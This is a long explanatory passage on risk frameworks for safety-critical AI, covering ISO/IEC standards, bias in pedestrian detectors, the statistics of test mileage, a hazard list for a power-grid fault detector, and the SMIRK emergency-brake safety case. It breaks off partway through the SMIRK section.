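# Risk frameworks for safety-critical AI, from data collection to operation

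## What a lifecycle risk framework does

A lifecycle risk framework is a procedure for finding and reducing the ways an AI system can cause harm, from the first decision about its purpose to its last day in use. The people who build and run the system use the framework to determine which risks to look for at each stage, how to reduce them, and when to stop or retrain the system. Such frameworks matter most for safety-critical systems, such as camera-based emergency brakes, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage.

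Much of the vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their general risk management methods predate most AI products. Engineers have had to adapt these methods because software that learns from data conflicts with two assumptions behind older safety work.

### Software without a specification

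The older assumption is that somebody has written down what the program must do, and engineers then check the program against that specification. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli write that software does not wear out as hardware does, so it "is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification".

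Nobody can write a usable specification for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers collect street images, label the people in them, and let a training procedure adjust millions of numbers until the model's output matches the labels. The model's behaviour comes from this data rather than from rules written by a programmer. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), lists this replacement of "human-coded logic" among the features of AI that change how organisations develop, justify and deploy systems. It makes justification particularly difficult, because a reviewer can read every line of the code that runs a pedestrian detector and still not know whether it will detect a child in a raincoat.

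A learned model can get worse while its code stays the same because of data drift, a change over time in a deployed system's inputs compared with its training data. This breaks another assumption of older safety work, that unmodified software will keep behaving as before. Ordinary software can also fail in a new environment, but its specification normally states which inputs it accepts, so someone may notice the mismatch. An image model returns an answer for any picture, including an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike its training data. Some systems also keep learning in use, which is one reason ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), treats AI risk as something that changes and needs repeated attention.

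### The general risk process

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018). ISO 31000 describes a loop that any organisation can apply to any kind of risk. The organisation sets the scope and the criteria, identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how serious it is, and evaluates the result against the criteria. It then treats the risks that fail the criteria, monitors and records the outcome, and may return to an earlier step as a result. ISO offers these guidelines as good practice, not as a basis for certification.

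A narrower version for safety appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014), or Guide 51. Its main audience is people who draft standards, though designers and regulators can follow the same steps:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and others whom the product affects.
2. Identify the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse.
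3. Identify each hazard, from installation to disposal.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk from each hazard.
5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it until it is.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad, whereas Guide 51 defines it as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC 23894 acknowledges that this difference often confuses people who try to apply the standards. The Guide 51 definition is the useful one for systems that can injure people.

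Guide 51 also splits likelihood into three parts. The first is exposure, which here means how often a child stands in the path of the car. The second is the hazardous event, the detector's failure to detect that child. The third is the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, since the driver may still brake. A detector's error rate covers only the second part, so the same detector can carry a small risk in a car with an attentive driver and a large one in a car with no driver.

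Someone must then decide how much risk is too much. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and lists cost effectiveness among the factors that may determine it. This definition does not give a number, so a maker has to turn it into an acceptance criterion, a threshold or judgement that it fixes in advance. Two makers can go through the loop in good faith and arrive at different thresholds. The risk that remains after all the measures is the residual risk. The guide discourages the adjective "safe", since buyers tend to read it as a promise of no risk, and recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

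Guide 51 sets a fixed order of priority for reducing risk: a safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Design comes first because guards can fail and people can ignore instructions, while a property of the design tends to keep working. In a car, a lower top speed in school streets is a design measure, and a separate radar that can trigger the brake is a guard. A warning in the owner's manual that the camera performs poorly on children comes last because it can reach only drivers, not the children at risk.

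### Five stages, one detector

For AI, the loop has to run at several points in a system's life. OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* follows the lifecycle from planning and design through data collection and model building to deployment, operation and monitoring, with the findings of each risk step informing the others. This report divides the lifecycle into five stages: scoping; data collection and preparation; training; evaluation and deployment; and operation and monitoring. Each stage has its own AI hazards, which are root causes of harm specific to AI, such as wrong labels or data drift. Some papers call them "AI safety concerns" or "AI risk sources".

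Pedestrian detection is a good example because researchers have measured which people detectors miss. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight published detectors on four sets of real street images, with more than 20,000 age labels and 16,000 gender labels added by hand. On average, the proportion of people missed was 20.14% higher for children than for adults. The gap between women and men was 1.19%, and between dark-skinned and light-skinned people 0.44%. These were research models, not the detectors in any car on sale, so the results show what can go wrong but are weak evidence of how often it does on the road.

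**Scoping.** The makers decide what the detector is for and the conditions in which it must work, such as road type, weather and speed. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). This choice affects who is exposed to the detector's errors. Li and colleagues found little difference between the sexes overall, but at night the detectors missed more women than men. A team can avoid this problem by leaving night driving out of the ODD, provided that something stops the car from relying on the detector after dark. If the team includes night driving, it will probably never see the problem unless it lists women at night as a case to check.

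**Data collection and preparation.** A model learns little about people who seldom appear in its training data, and a test set with the same gap won't reveal the problem. Three of the four datasets came from European cities and included so few dark-skinned people that Li and colleagues did not attempt a skin-tone comparison on them. Their reassuring 0.44% comes from the one American dataset. They also labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, because annotators can't reliably judge age and gender otherwise. The comparison therefore excludes distant and half-hidden people, who are harder to detect.

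**Training.** The training procedure minimises a loss function, a formula that turns each error into a penalty. This formula usually ignores how dangerous each error is. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) illustrates this with pedestrian detection, where missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic but detecting one who is not there leads at worst to needless hard braking. One remedy is to include the harm in the formula. If $L(x, \hat{y}, y)$ is the harm of predicting $\hat{y}$ in situation $x$ when the truth is $y$, training should minimise the expected value of $L$ rather than the number of errors.

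Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*. They gave each pedestrian in the training data a criticality score, based on distance and a worst-case estimate of the time to collision, and used the scores to weight the loss. Two detectors trained this way missed fewer of the critical pedestrians and did no worse on the rest. But the weights don't account for who the pedestrian is. A child and an adult at the same spot on the same course would get similar weights, so there is no particular reason to expect the gap between them to close.

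**Evaluation and deployment.** At this stage, the makers compare the model with the acceptance criterion, but an average can hide poor performance on a subset of the data. Suppose children make up 5% of the pedestrians in a test set, and the detector misses 30% of them and 10% of the adults. The overall miss rate is 11%, so the detector meets a criterion of "below 12%". To guard against this, makers usually report results by data slice, a subset such as children or night scenes, and test robustness, meaning how well performance holds up under noise, bad weather or deliberate attack.

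Results on slices of the data also need careful reading. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes an audit that selects a fixed number of images showing risky conditions: crowds, small pedestrians and people partly hidden from view. Recall, the share of pedestrians found, was 4.5% on a random sample and 12.7% on the risky one, because the risky sample held more pedestrians and more images in which the detector reported any pedestrian at all. The detector was no better at hard cases, and its miss rates remained high in the slices of small and partly hidden pedestrians.

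**Operation and monitoring.** The organisation that develops or sells the system is its provider, and the one that uses it is its deployer. After release, both should watch for drift, which can happen when a taxi fleet moves to a snowier city or a workshop fits a different camera. Collecting and reviewing performance and incident data after release is called post-market monitoring. A pedestrian detector's log contains no detection for a person the model missed, so the provider needs another signal, such as a driver's sudden braking or a radar echo with no matching camera detection. It also needs a rule for how many such events should trigger retraining or a halt.

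### One flaw, four kinds of risk

A detector that misses children is primarily a safety risk, because a child may die. It is also a fairness risk, because the danger falls more heavily on one group. Reducing one risk can increase the other. A provider could equalise the miss rates by making the detector worse for adults, which would remove the unfairness but injure more people. It could also add thousands of images of adults to the training data, which would lower the total number of misses but widen the gap between adults and children. The goals do not always conflict, however. Li and colleagues found that detectors could be both more accurate and fairer in brighter scenes.

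Security risk comes from deliberate attacks. Anyone who learns which shapes or clothes the detector misses can exploit them. An attacker might also create the flaw through data poisoning, for instance by adding images of children who aren't labeled to the training set. An error rate from random testing is a poor guide in either case, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Security risk also makes openness harder, since a table of miss rates by group is useful to attackers as well as regulators.

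Legal risk is the chance that the provider or deployer breaches a legal duty. An injured family may sue, and a regulator may act before anybody is hurt if the provider cannot show that it looked for the problem. These duties vary by place. The EU AI Act requires risk management for high-risk systems, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) risk framework is voluntary.

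Because one flaw can pose all four risks, the people who manage each risk need to know about each other's fixes. ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns that a measure against one risk can create another that is intolerable.

### Why testing alone rarely suffices

A natural response to all this is to drive the car until everyone is satisfied. The trouble is arithmetic. Let $p$ be the probability of failure in one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent and $p$ stays constant. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record, set

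$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so after $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is $p \approx 3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

If each hour of operation counts as a trial, showing fewer than one failure per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours, or some 340 years for a single machine. A thousand machines running day and night would need about four months. Higher confidence requires more failure-free hours. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) puts the numerator at 2.99 for 95% confidence and 9.21 for 99.99%.

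*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would turn up at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the system is good enough.

Road deaths are rare per mile, so demonstrating the safety of autonomous cars by driving them takes many miles. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars match that rate takes 275 million miles without a death. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives 844 million miles for a target twice as strict as its own human baseline, with a safety factor of 2. Kalra and Paddock concluded in their RAND Corporation study, *Driving to Safety*,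 that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, since the fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years. Aviation-style targets require even more testing. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculated an expected test time of 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

These totals also hold only if the system stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles, and retraining a model is such a change. A provider also cannot count every observation as separate evidence. To support a claim that the detector misses fewer than one child in a thousand, the provider needs about 3,000 independent encounters with children and no misses. A hundred successive video frames of the same child count as far fewer than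 a hundred independent encounters.

Evidence gathered before road testing can reduce the number of test miles needed. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many fatality-free miles a cautious assessor should demand, given some prior confidence that the car is already a hundred times safer than a human driver. The 275 million miles fall to 69 million with 90% prior confidence and rise to 476 million with 10%. Road miles cannot justify that prior confidence, so support for it has to come from elsewhere, for instance from verification of a simple backup system that stops the car without any machine learning.

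### The safety case

A safety case combines such mixed evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The top claim might be that an emergency brake is acceptably safe in daytime town traffic at speeds below 50 km/h. Narrower claims support it: the training data include enough children, the miss rate in every slice meets the criterion, a radar covers the remaining misses, and monitoring will reveal drift in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the author has to state the assumptions openly so that a critic can challenge a specific step in the argument.

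A checklist requires less justification than a safety case. The entry "Tested for bias: yes" can be truthful even if the test images contained almost no dark-skinned people. A safety case must include an explanation of why that test was good enough to support the claim, and writing the explanation should reveal the gap in the images.

A management system standard, by contrast, covers the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and continual improvement, and applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. Certification to the standard is some evidence that a company will notice and correct its mistakes, but not that a given detector detects children. It also does not settle whether the company complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act notes that the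 goals and definitions of 42001 do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires.

The provider usually writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so much depends on whether an independent reviewer has the time, access and authority to reject it. There is also little evidence yet on how well any of these methods work. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) found that current approaches to AI risk assessment often remain theoretical or limited to one domain, without thorough validation across organisations.

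## A fault detector for power grids: a hazard list applied stage by stage

When a power line falls onto dry soil or sags into a tree, current leaks into the ground. If the path conducts poorly, engineers call this a high-impedance ground fault. The current can be too weak to trip ordinary protection equipment but still start a wildfire, and even specialists have trouble recognising the fault in measurements. In *AI Hazard Management* (2023), Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich illustrate a risk framework for AI systems in general with a neural network designed to detect these faults.

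The network reads voltage and current over time and reports whether a fault is present. Its alerts go to a human operator, who decides what to do and may shut down the grid. A missed fault can start a fire, and a false alarm can lead the operator to cut off people's electricity or to start ignoring alerts. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms, because faults are rare and the network runs continuously. If it made one decision per second and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of them, the operator would get about 86 false alarms a day.

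### Twenty-four root causes

The framework starts from a list of known hazards. In a preliminary hazard analysis, a long-established method in safety engineering, a team goes through such a list for a type of product and asks which hazards apply. The EU's machinery directive contains a list for machines, and Schnitzer and colleagues wanted an equivalent for AI hazards, the root causes of a harm. In the grid, the harm is the fire after a missed fault. The detector could miss the fault because the training data had wrong labels or because the grid has changed since training, and fixing one of these causes doesn't fix the other.

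The entries come from standards and from research on safety, ethics and security. Nine of the 24 cite a 2022 taxonomy by Steimers and Schneider. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, the taxonomy separates ethical sources of risk, such as unfairness, from those that affect reliability and robustness. The table lists all 24 entries. The stages are scoping (1), data collection and preparation (2), training (3), evaluation and deployment (4), and operation and monitoring (5).

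| Hazard | What goes wrong | Stages | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD | Nobody can test for conditions that nobody wrote down | 1, 2, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Wrong degree of automation | The system acts with too little human control | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Poorly planned performance requirements | The metrics do not reflect the system's purpose | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Procedural | System |
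| Insufficient development documentation | Auditors cannot reconstruct decisions | 1, 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
| Wrong degree of transparency to users | Users misunderstand or misuse the system | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Missing hardware requirements | Computing power runs short | 1, 4, 5 | Procedural | Application |
| Untrustworthy data source | Data from outside are of poor quality | 2 | Procedural | System |
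| Lack of data understanding | Developers overlook flaws in the data | 2, 3 | Procedural | System |
| Discriminatory data bias | The data put groups of people at a disadvantage | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
| Harm to privacy | The data expose personal information | 2 | Socio-technical | System |
| Incorrect labels | The model learns wrong answers | 2 | Technical | System |
| Data poisoning | An attacker plants malicious training examples | 2 | Technical | System |
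| Insufficient data representation | The training data lack rare cases or differ from real inputs | 2 | Technical | System |
| Problems of synthetic data | Simulated data differ from real data in ways that affect the model | 2 | Technical | System |
| Inappropriate data splitting | Test data leak into development | 2 | Procedural | System |
| Poor model design choices | Developers pick an unsuitable model | 1, 3 | Procedural | System |
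| Over- and underfitting | The model follows the training data too closely or too loosely | 3 | Technical | System |
| Lack of explainability | Developers cannot see why the model errs | 3 | Socio-technical | System |
| Unreliability in corner cases | Rare or ambiguous inputs cause erratic output | 3 | Technical | System |
| Lack of robustness | Small changes in the input alter the output | 3 | Technical | System |
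| Uncertainty concerns | The model gives no usable level of confidence | 3 | Technical | System |
| Operational data issues | Real inputs differ from the test set at launch | 4 | Technical | Application |
| Data drift | The inputs change over time | 5 | Technical | System |
| Concept drift | The link between inputs and correct outputs changes | 5 | Technical | System |

The last three columns are the framework's three axes. A team uses the stage to decide when to look for a hazard. The data collection and preparation stage has eleven entries, the most of any stage. Because some hazards belong to several stages, one full pass through the lifecycle takes 40 checks.

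How developers handle a hazard depends on its mode. Technical hazards have metrics and known remedies, some of which can be automated. To detect overfitting, for example, developers compare the model's performance on training data with its performance on unseen data. Socio-technical hazards also have metrics, but people must first decide what counts as fair or private. Procedural hazards are mistakes in how people work. The framework offers no metrics for these, so the person responsible writes down the reasons for a decision and a second person reviews them.

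The level indicates who should act. A system-level hazard concerns the software and is mainly the developer's responsibility. An application-level hazard also involves the hardware or the surroundings, so a wider group, including domain experts, should address it. The level is a less useful guide after the detector is sold. The list puts data drift at the system level, making it mainly the developer's responsibility, but the utility running the detector holds the incoming data and would notice a change first. The framework does not divide the work between provider and deployer, so they would have to do so in a contract.

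### The loop at each stage

At every stage the team follows the same steps, adapted from ISO 31000. In the identification step, the team first keeps only the hazards that can arise at that stage. Domain experts and data scientists then remove those that do not apply to the product, and they must record a reason for each decision.

Assessment comes next. It merges two ISO steps because estimating a risk and judging it overlap heavily in AI development. The team chooses a metric for each remaining hazard and sets an acceptance criterion. If the system fails the criterion, the team picks a remedy, applies it and assesses the system again. The team documents all of this so that an auditor can follow the reasoning.

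Schnitzer and colleagues recommend that domain experts, data scientists and business representatives set the acceptance criteria together, since an error that is tolerable in one product may be disastrous in another. This group does not include the people who live near the power lines, although they bear most of the fire risk. Business representatives also have a reason to prefer criteria that are cheaper to meet.

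The loop ends when the system meets every criterion or the team concludes that it cannot. In the second case, the framework requires a warning to the developer and additional safeguards, but it does not prohibit releasing the system.

A list also cannot help a team find a hazard that is missing from it. Schnitzer and colleagues call their list preliminary and expected to add entries after studying further cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, but most teams could not discuss that many one by one, and many have nothing to do with power lines. A team can supplement its list with less effort by holding a structured brainstorming session early in the project, a technique called HAZID. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that participants also look for initiating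 events, consequences and existing controls.

### Robustness and its price

The study follows four hazards through the loop. It dismisses the first, discriminatory data bias, at the identification step. The second is lack of robustness, which matters because power grid measurements can be noisy.

To assess it, data scientists and domain experts create a disturbed copy of the data, mainly by simulation. They then set the largest drop in performance they will tolerate. If $A$ is the performance on the original data and $A'$ the performance on the disturbed copy, the criterion is

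$$A - A' \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerated drop. If the network fails, the team can retrain it with disturbed examples added to the training data.

Retraining may lower the network's overall performance, an effect known as the robustness–accuracy trade-off. A high-impedance fault produces only a small disturbance, so a network that learns to ignore small disturbances may also miss some faults.

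The study does not measure this effect, but a hypothetical example can illustrate it. Suppose the network finds 98% of faults in clean signals and 85% in noisy ones, and the team tolerates a drop of up to 5 percentage points. The actual drop is 13 points, so the team retrains the network. It now finds 94% of faults in clean signals and 91% in noisy ones. The drop of 3 points meets the robustness criterion, but the network misses three times as many faults in clean signals as before, 6 in 100 instead of 2.

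Which network is safer depends on how often faults occur in noisy signals. If that share is $q$, the expected misses per 100 faults are

$$\text{before: } 2(1-q) + 15q = 2 + 13q, \qquad \text{after: } 6(1-q) + 9q = 6 + 3q.$$

The retrained network misses fewer faults than the original only if $q$, the share of faults that come with noise, is above 0.4. In a grid where $q$ is 0.1, retraining would raise the misses from 3.3 to 6.3 per 100 faults, even though the retrained network passes its robustness test.

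A treated hazard therefore needs a second assessment that covers overall performance as well as robustness, and the framework requires this. A team that checked only the drop in performance could pass by making the network worse on clean signals.

The remedy can also bring back hazards from an earlier stage. If the disturbed examples come from a simulator, the team has to check whether they resemble real noise. The list places synthetic-data hazards only under data preparation and robustness under training, so a team that works through the stages strictly in order would finish checking synthetic data before it had generated any.

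### What the operator sees

The third hazard is an inappropriate degree of transparency to users. Nobody can tell from a deep neural network why it reported a fault, yet the operator may have to shut down the grid based on that report. Schnitzer and colleagues consider a numerical measure of transparency unworkable, so they assess it by judgement, taking into account that the users are experts. Their remedy is a dashboard that shows the operator each detected fault and the input data behind it.

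The dashboard lets the operator catch obvious errors, such as an alert caused by a dead sensor. It helps less with difficult cases. The detector was built because even specialists find these faults hard to identify, so an operator looking at the same voltage curve may be unable to tell whether the alert is right. The curve also does not show which of its features led to the decision.

A bigger gap is that operators review only alerts, and a missed fault produces none. Their oversight can reduce unnecessary shutdowns, but it does little about missed faults, which are the errors that start fires. A team could test the dashboard by showing operators a mix of correct and false alerts and counting how many they judge correctly with and without it.

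### Detecting drift

Data drift, the fourth hazard, is likely in this application. Grids differ in size and location, and temperature and humidity affect the measurements, so a network trained on one grid may perform differently on another. Climate change could shift the inputs even if the detector stays in one place. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest retraining the network with data from the new location when a move is planned. To catch unforeseen changes, they propose periodically comparing a sample of recent inputs with the training data and taking countermeasures, such as retraining, if the two differ significantly.

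They do not specify a statistic, a threshold or an interval. A common choice for a single measured quantity, such as the peak current in each time window, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the share of training values at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{op}}(x)$ the same share among recent values. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{train}}(x) - F_{\text{op}}(x) \right|.$$

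With a very large training set and $n$ independent recent values, $D$ exceeds roughly $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ in 5% of checks if nothing has changed. This threshold is 0.136 for 100 values and 0.0136 for 10,000. The check can therefore miss a serious shift when the sample is small, and will flag a trivial one when the sample is huge. The team has to decide separately how large a change matters for the detector.

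False alarms are more likely with grid data because measurements taken seconds apart are not independent and a team will want to watch several quantities at once. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The usual remedies are to space out the samples and use a stricter threshold for each test. Comparing January with earlier Januaries also helps, since otherwise normal winter changes look like drift.

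None of this catches concept drift, in which the same input comes to mean something else. For instance, new equipment on a line might produce a pattern that used to occur only during faults. The network's answers could then become wrong even though its inputs stay within the familiar range. To notice this, the utility has to check the answers by sending crews to inspect lines, including some where the network reported no fault. The hazard list has a separate entry for concept drift, but the case study does not work through it.

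Retraining is also difficult because faults are rare. A new location may supply plenty of normal data but hardly any examples of faults. The team may have to simulate them, which raises the problem of synthetic data again. New data also give an attacker a new opportunity for data poisoning, another hazard that the list places only in the data stage. A provider that retrains after release should therefore repeat the checks from that stage instead of treating the update as maintenance.

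### Two exclusions

Schnitzer and colleagues argue that discriminatory bias can have no impact here because the network learns from voltages and currents, which contain no information about people. Their definition partly supports this, since it covers only systematic discrimination against groups of people through flaws in the data and leaves other gaps in the data to other entries in the list.

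But according to the same study, performance will probably vary by location. If most of the training data came from damp lowlands and the network missed more faults in dry hills, hill residents would bear more of the fire risk, even though no record mentioned them. Dry vegetation also burns more easily, so each missed fault there could do more damage. The study doesn't report results by location, so it doesn't show whether such a gap exists.

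A team might still find the problem under insufficient representation or data drift. Those entries would lead it to ask whether the network works in the hills, but not whether one community faces more risk than another or whether that is acceptable. The practical remedy is to treat each region as a data slice, report its miss rate and set an acceptance criterion for the worst region. The stage codes make a team less likely to do this because they assign bias only to data preparation. A team that dismisses bias at that stage will not be prompted to consider it again when the detector moves to a new grid.

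The second exclusion covers adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. Schnitzer and colleagues consider such inputs extremely unlikely because creating them and getting them into the system would take great effort. They therefore test robustness only against noise.

This is a reasonable argument about one type of attack. Somebody who can alter the measurements has simpler options than a carefully designed disturbance, such as replaying an hour of normal readings while a line is down. But the exclusion is too narrow, because a replay would hide a fault just as well. The argument also addresses only the likelihood of an attack, not its severity, which in this case includes wildfires. Attacks can also become easier over time, so the judgement needs a review date.

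The study lists no security specialist among the people who made this judgement. An assessment of the detector could draw on the specialists who apply utilities' own security guidance, which the section on US critical infrastructure discusses. The framework does require teams to record their reasons for excluding a hazard, so a reviewer can challenge the argument about attackers' effort. This would be much harder if the hazard had been left out without explanation.

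### Four hours of interviews

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the framework on a small scale. They simulated its application by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. The framework is designed to run alongside development, but it did not do so here. Several steps remained hypothetical. For example, the treatment of robustness begins by assuming that the network failed the robustness test. They report no miss rate before or after treatment, and no measured reduction in risk.

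Such an interview can show that the questions make sense to the people who would have to answer them, and it can reveal unclear entries or decisions that nobody is in a position to make. The results are modest but useful here, since the four hazards led to four different kinds of answer, from a documented dismissal to a monitoring plan. The interview time is a poor guide to how long real use would take. Going through all 40 checks in four hours would leave six minutes for each, with no time to build a test set or retrain a network.

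The interview cannot show whether the list is complete or whether a team does better with it than without it. This version of the list was assembled around the requirements of the same power-grid project, so a good fit was to be expected. The paper's conclusion that the case "showed the framework's effectiveness" therefore goes further than the evidence.

Researchers could run a stronger test by planting known flaws in a detector, such as mislabelled faults, test data that leaked into training, and a grid missing from the data. They could then give the detector to several teams, provide the list to half of them, and compare how many flaws each team found and how long it took. Testing the final detectors on grids that none of the teams had seen would show whether finding more flaws led to fewer missed faults.

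### Later uses of the list

The same research group has continued to use the list in *EAM Diagrams* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner). Assessors who know the 24 hazards still have to work out where each might occur in a system, so the paper proposes three diagrams, one for the system's surroundings, one for its working parts and one for how developers train its models. The surroundings can change the risk considerably. For instance, a driverless train is much less likely to hit someone at a station with platform doors, even though the doors don't improve its software. The researchers based their requirements on unstructured interviews with data scientists and illustrate the diagrams with a driverless vehicle that detects people.

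The list also reappears in a driverless-train study, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), which renames its entries "AI safety concerns". *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) leaves a formal comparison between the list and the EU AI Act to future work.

It is less clear whether Siemens has extended the list to generative AI. The original entries mainly concern deep neural networks of the kind used in the grid, and none specifically covers a system that invents facts in its answers. According to ESWC's *Keynotes Announcement* for a 2025 research conference, Siemens was rolling out a risk management process for generative AI under Sonja Zillner, who co-wrote the framework. *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!* (Kuttner, 2026), a presentation by a member of the company's works council,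 lists a "GenAI Risk Management Methodology" among the rules Siemens has introduced. Neither source connects this process to the 24 hazards or reports how well it works.

There appears to be no independent evaluation of the framework. The three later papers that use or discuss the list all share authors with the original, and none measures whether teams that use it build safer systems.

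## A pedestrian emergency brake: a complete safety case for one learned component

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency brake from a Swedish project, and it exists only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the brake's learned component, built with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. The project applied the method from hazard analysis through to test results and published nearly everything. The power-grid study used a different framework, tried out its hazard list in interviews and reported no measurements.

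The code, images and test reports are public, so outsiders can check the argument. The published tables show that a safeguard against false braking made the system far worse at recognising a road worker, a problem the paper does not discuss.

### Six stages

York first issued AMLAS as guidance in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. AMLAS covers one learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, rather than the whole car. The safety work runs in parallel with development. Each stage produces artefacts (documents, data sets or test results) and ends with one part of the safety argument.

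| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements for the model, with a validation report |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data |
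| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The trained model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model; verification data that its developers have not used | Independent verification results |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the system and its environment | A log of deployment assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, integration test results |

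York supplies an argument template for each stage, with blanks for the system's details. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment, and the artefacts supply the evidence. The whole argument assumes that the earlier hazard analysis identified the right safety requirements. If that analysis missed a hazard, the system can still be dangerous even when every later stage succeeds.

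Paterson and colleagues use a stop-sign detector to show how to derive a numerical requirement from a hazard. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction at speed. Safety engineers first decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs on those miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so they then work out how many frames the detector must get right, and at what distance, for the car to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, though the paper does not give the figures used to derive the 95%.

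Stage 2 converts this into a score that developers can compute, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold in rain, fog, glare and poor light. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed detections into one number. Few errors of one kind could therefore offset many of another, so the developers must show that a model that scores 0.90 also meets the original requirements.

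SMIRK's safety case includes all 34 artefacts listed in the 2021 guidance. The 2025 version of the guidance lists 36. The main changes are in the deployment stage, where developers must now record their assumptions about the final hardware and check that they hold.

### Two hazards and some borrowed thresholds

SMIRK assists a driver on country roads. Its operational design domain is deliberately small: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar detects objects. If it calculates that the car will hit something in less than four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector and a set of simple rules, such as "pedestrians do not fly", can reject the detection. If neither does, the car brakes at full power.

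All the partner organisations took part in a workshop to identify hazards, and they found two. SMIRK may miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian (ghost braking), which can be fatal too, and the driver cannot counteract it. The top-level safety requirement is therefore that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

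The team set numerical limits for the detector. Within 80 metres, it must find pedestrians with 93% accuracy and raise false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. Other limits cover how precisely it locates people and how fast it runs.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in York's guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research on pedestrian detection. They checked the 93% in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries, as the stop-sign example suggests doing. A reviewer can trace each test result to a limit, but not from there to a level of risk.

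Reviewers from the partner organisations also inspected the requirements line by line. This led to two additional requirements, that the detector must recognise pedestrians of any size and that it must recognise pedestrians of any appearance, and the second proved important.

### Eight simulated people

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For SMIRK, completeness means images of every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to running. Balance means enough examples to treat pedestrians fairly regardless of gender and age.

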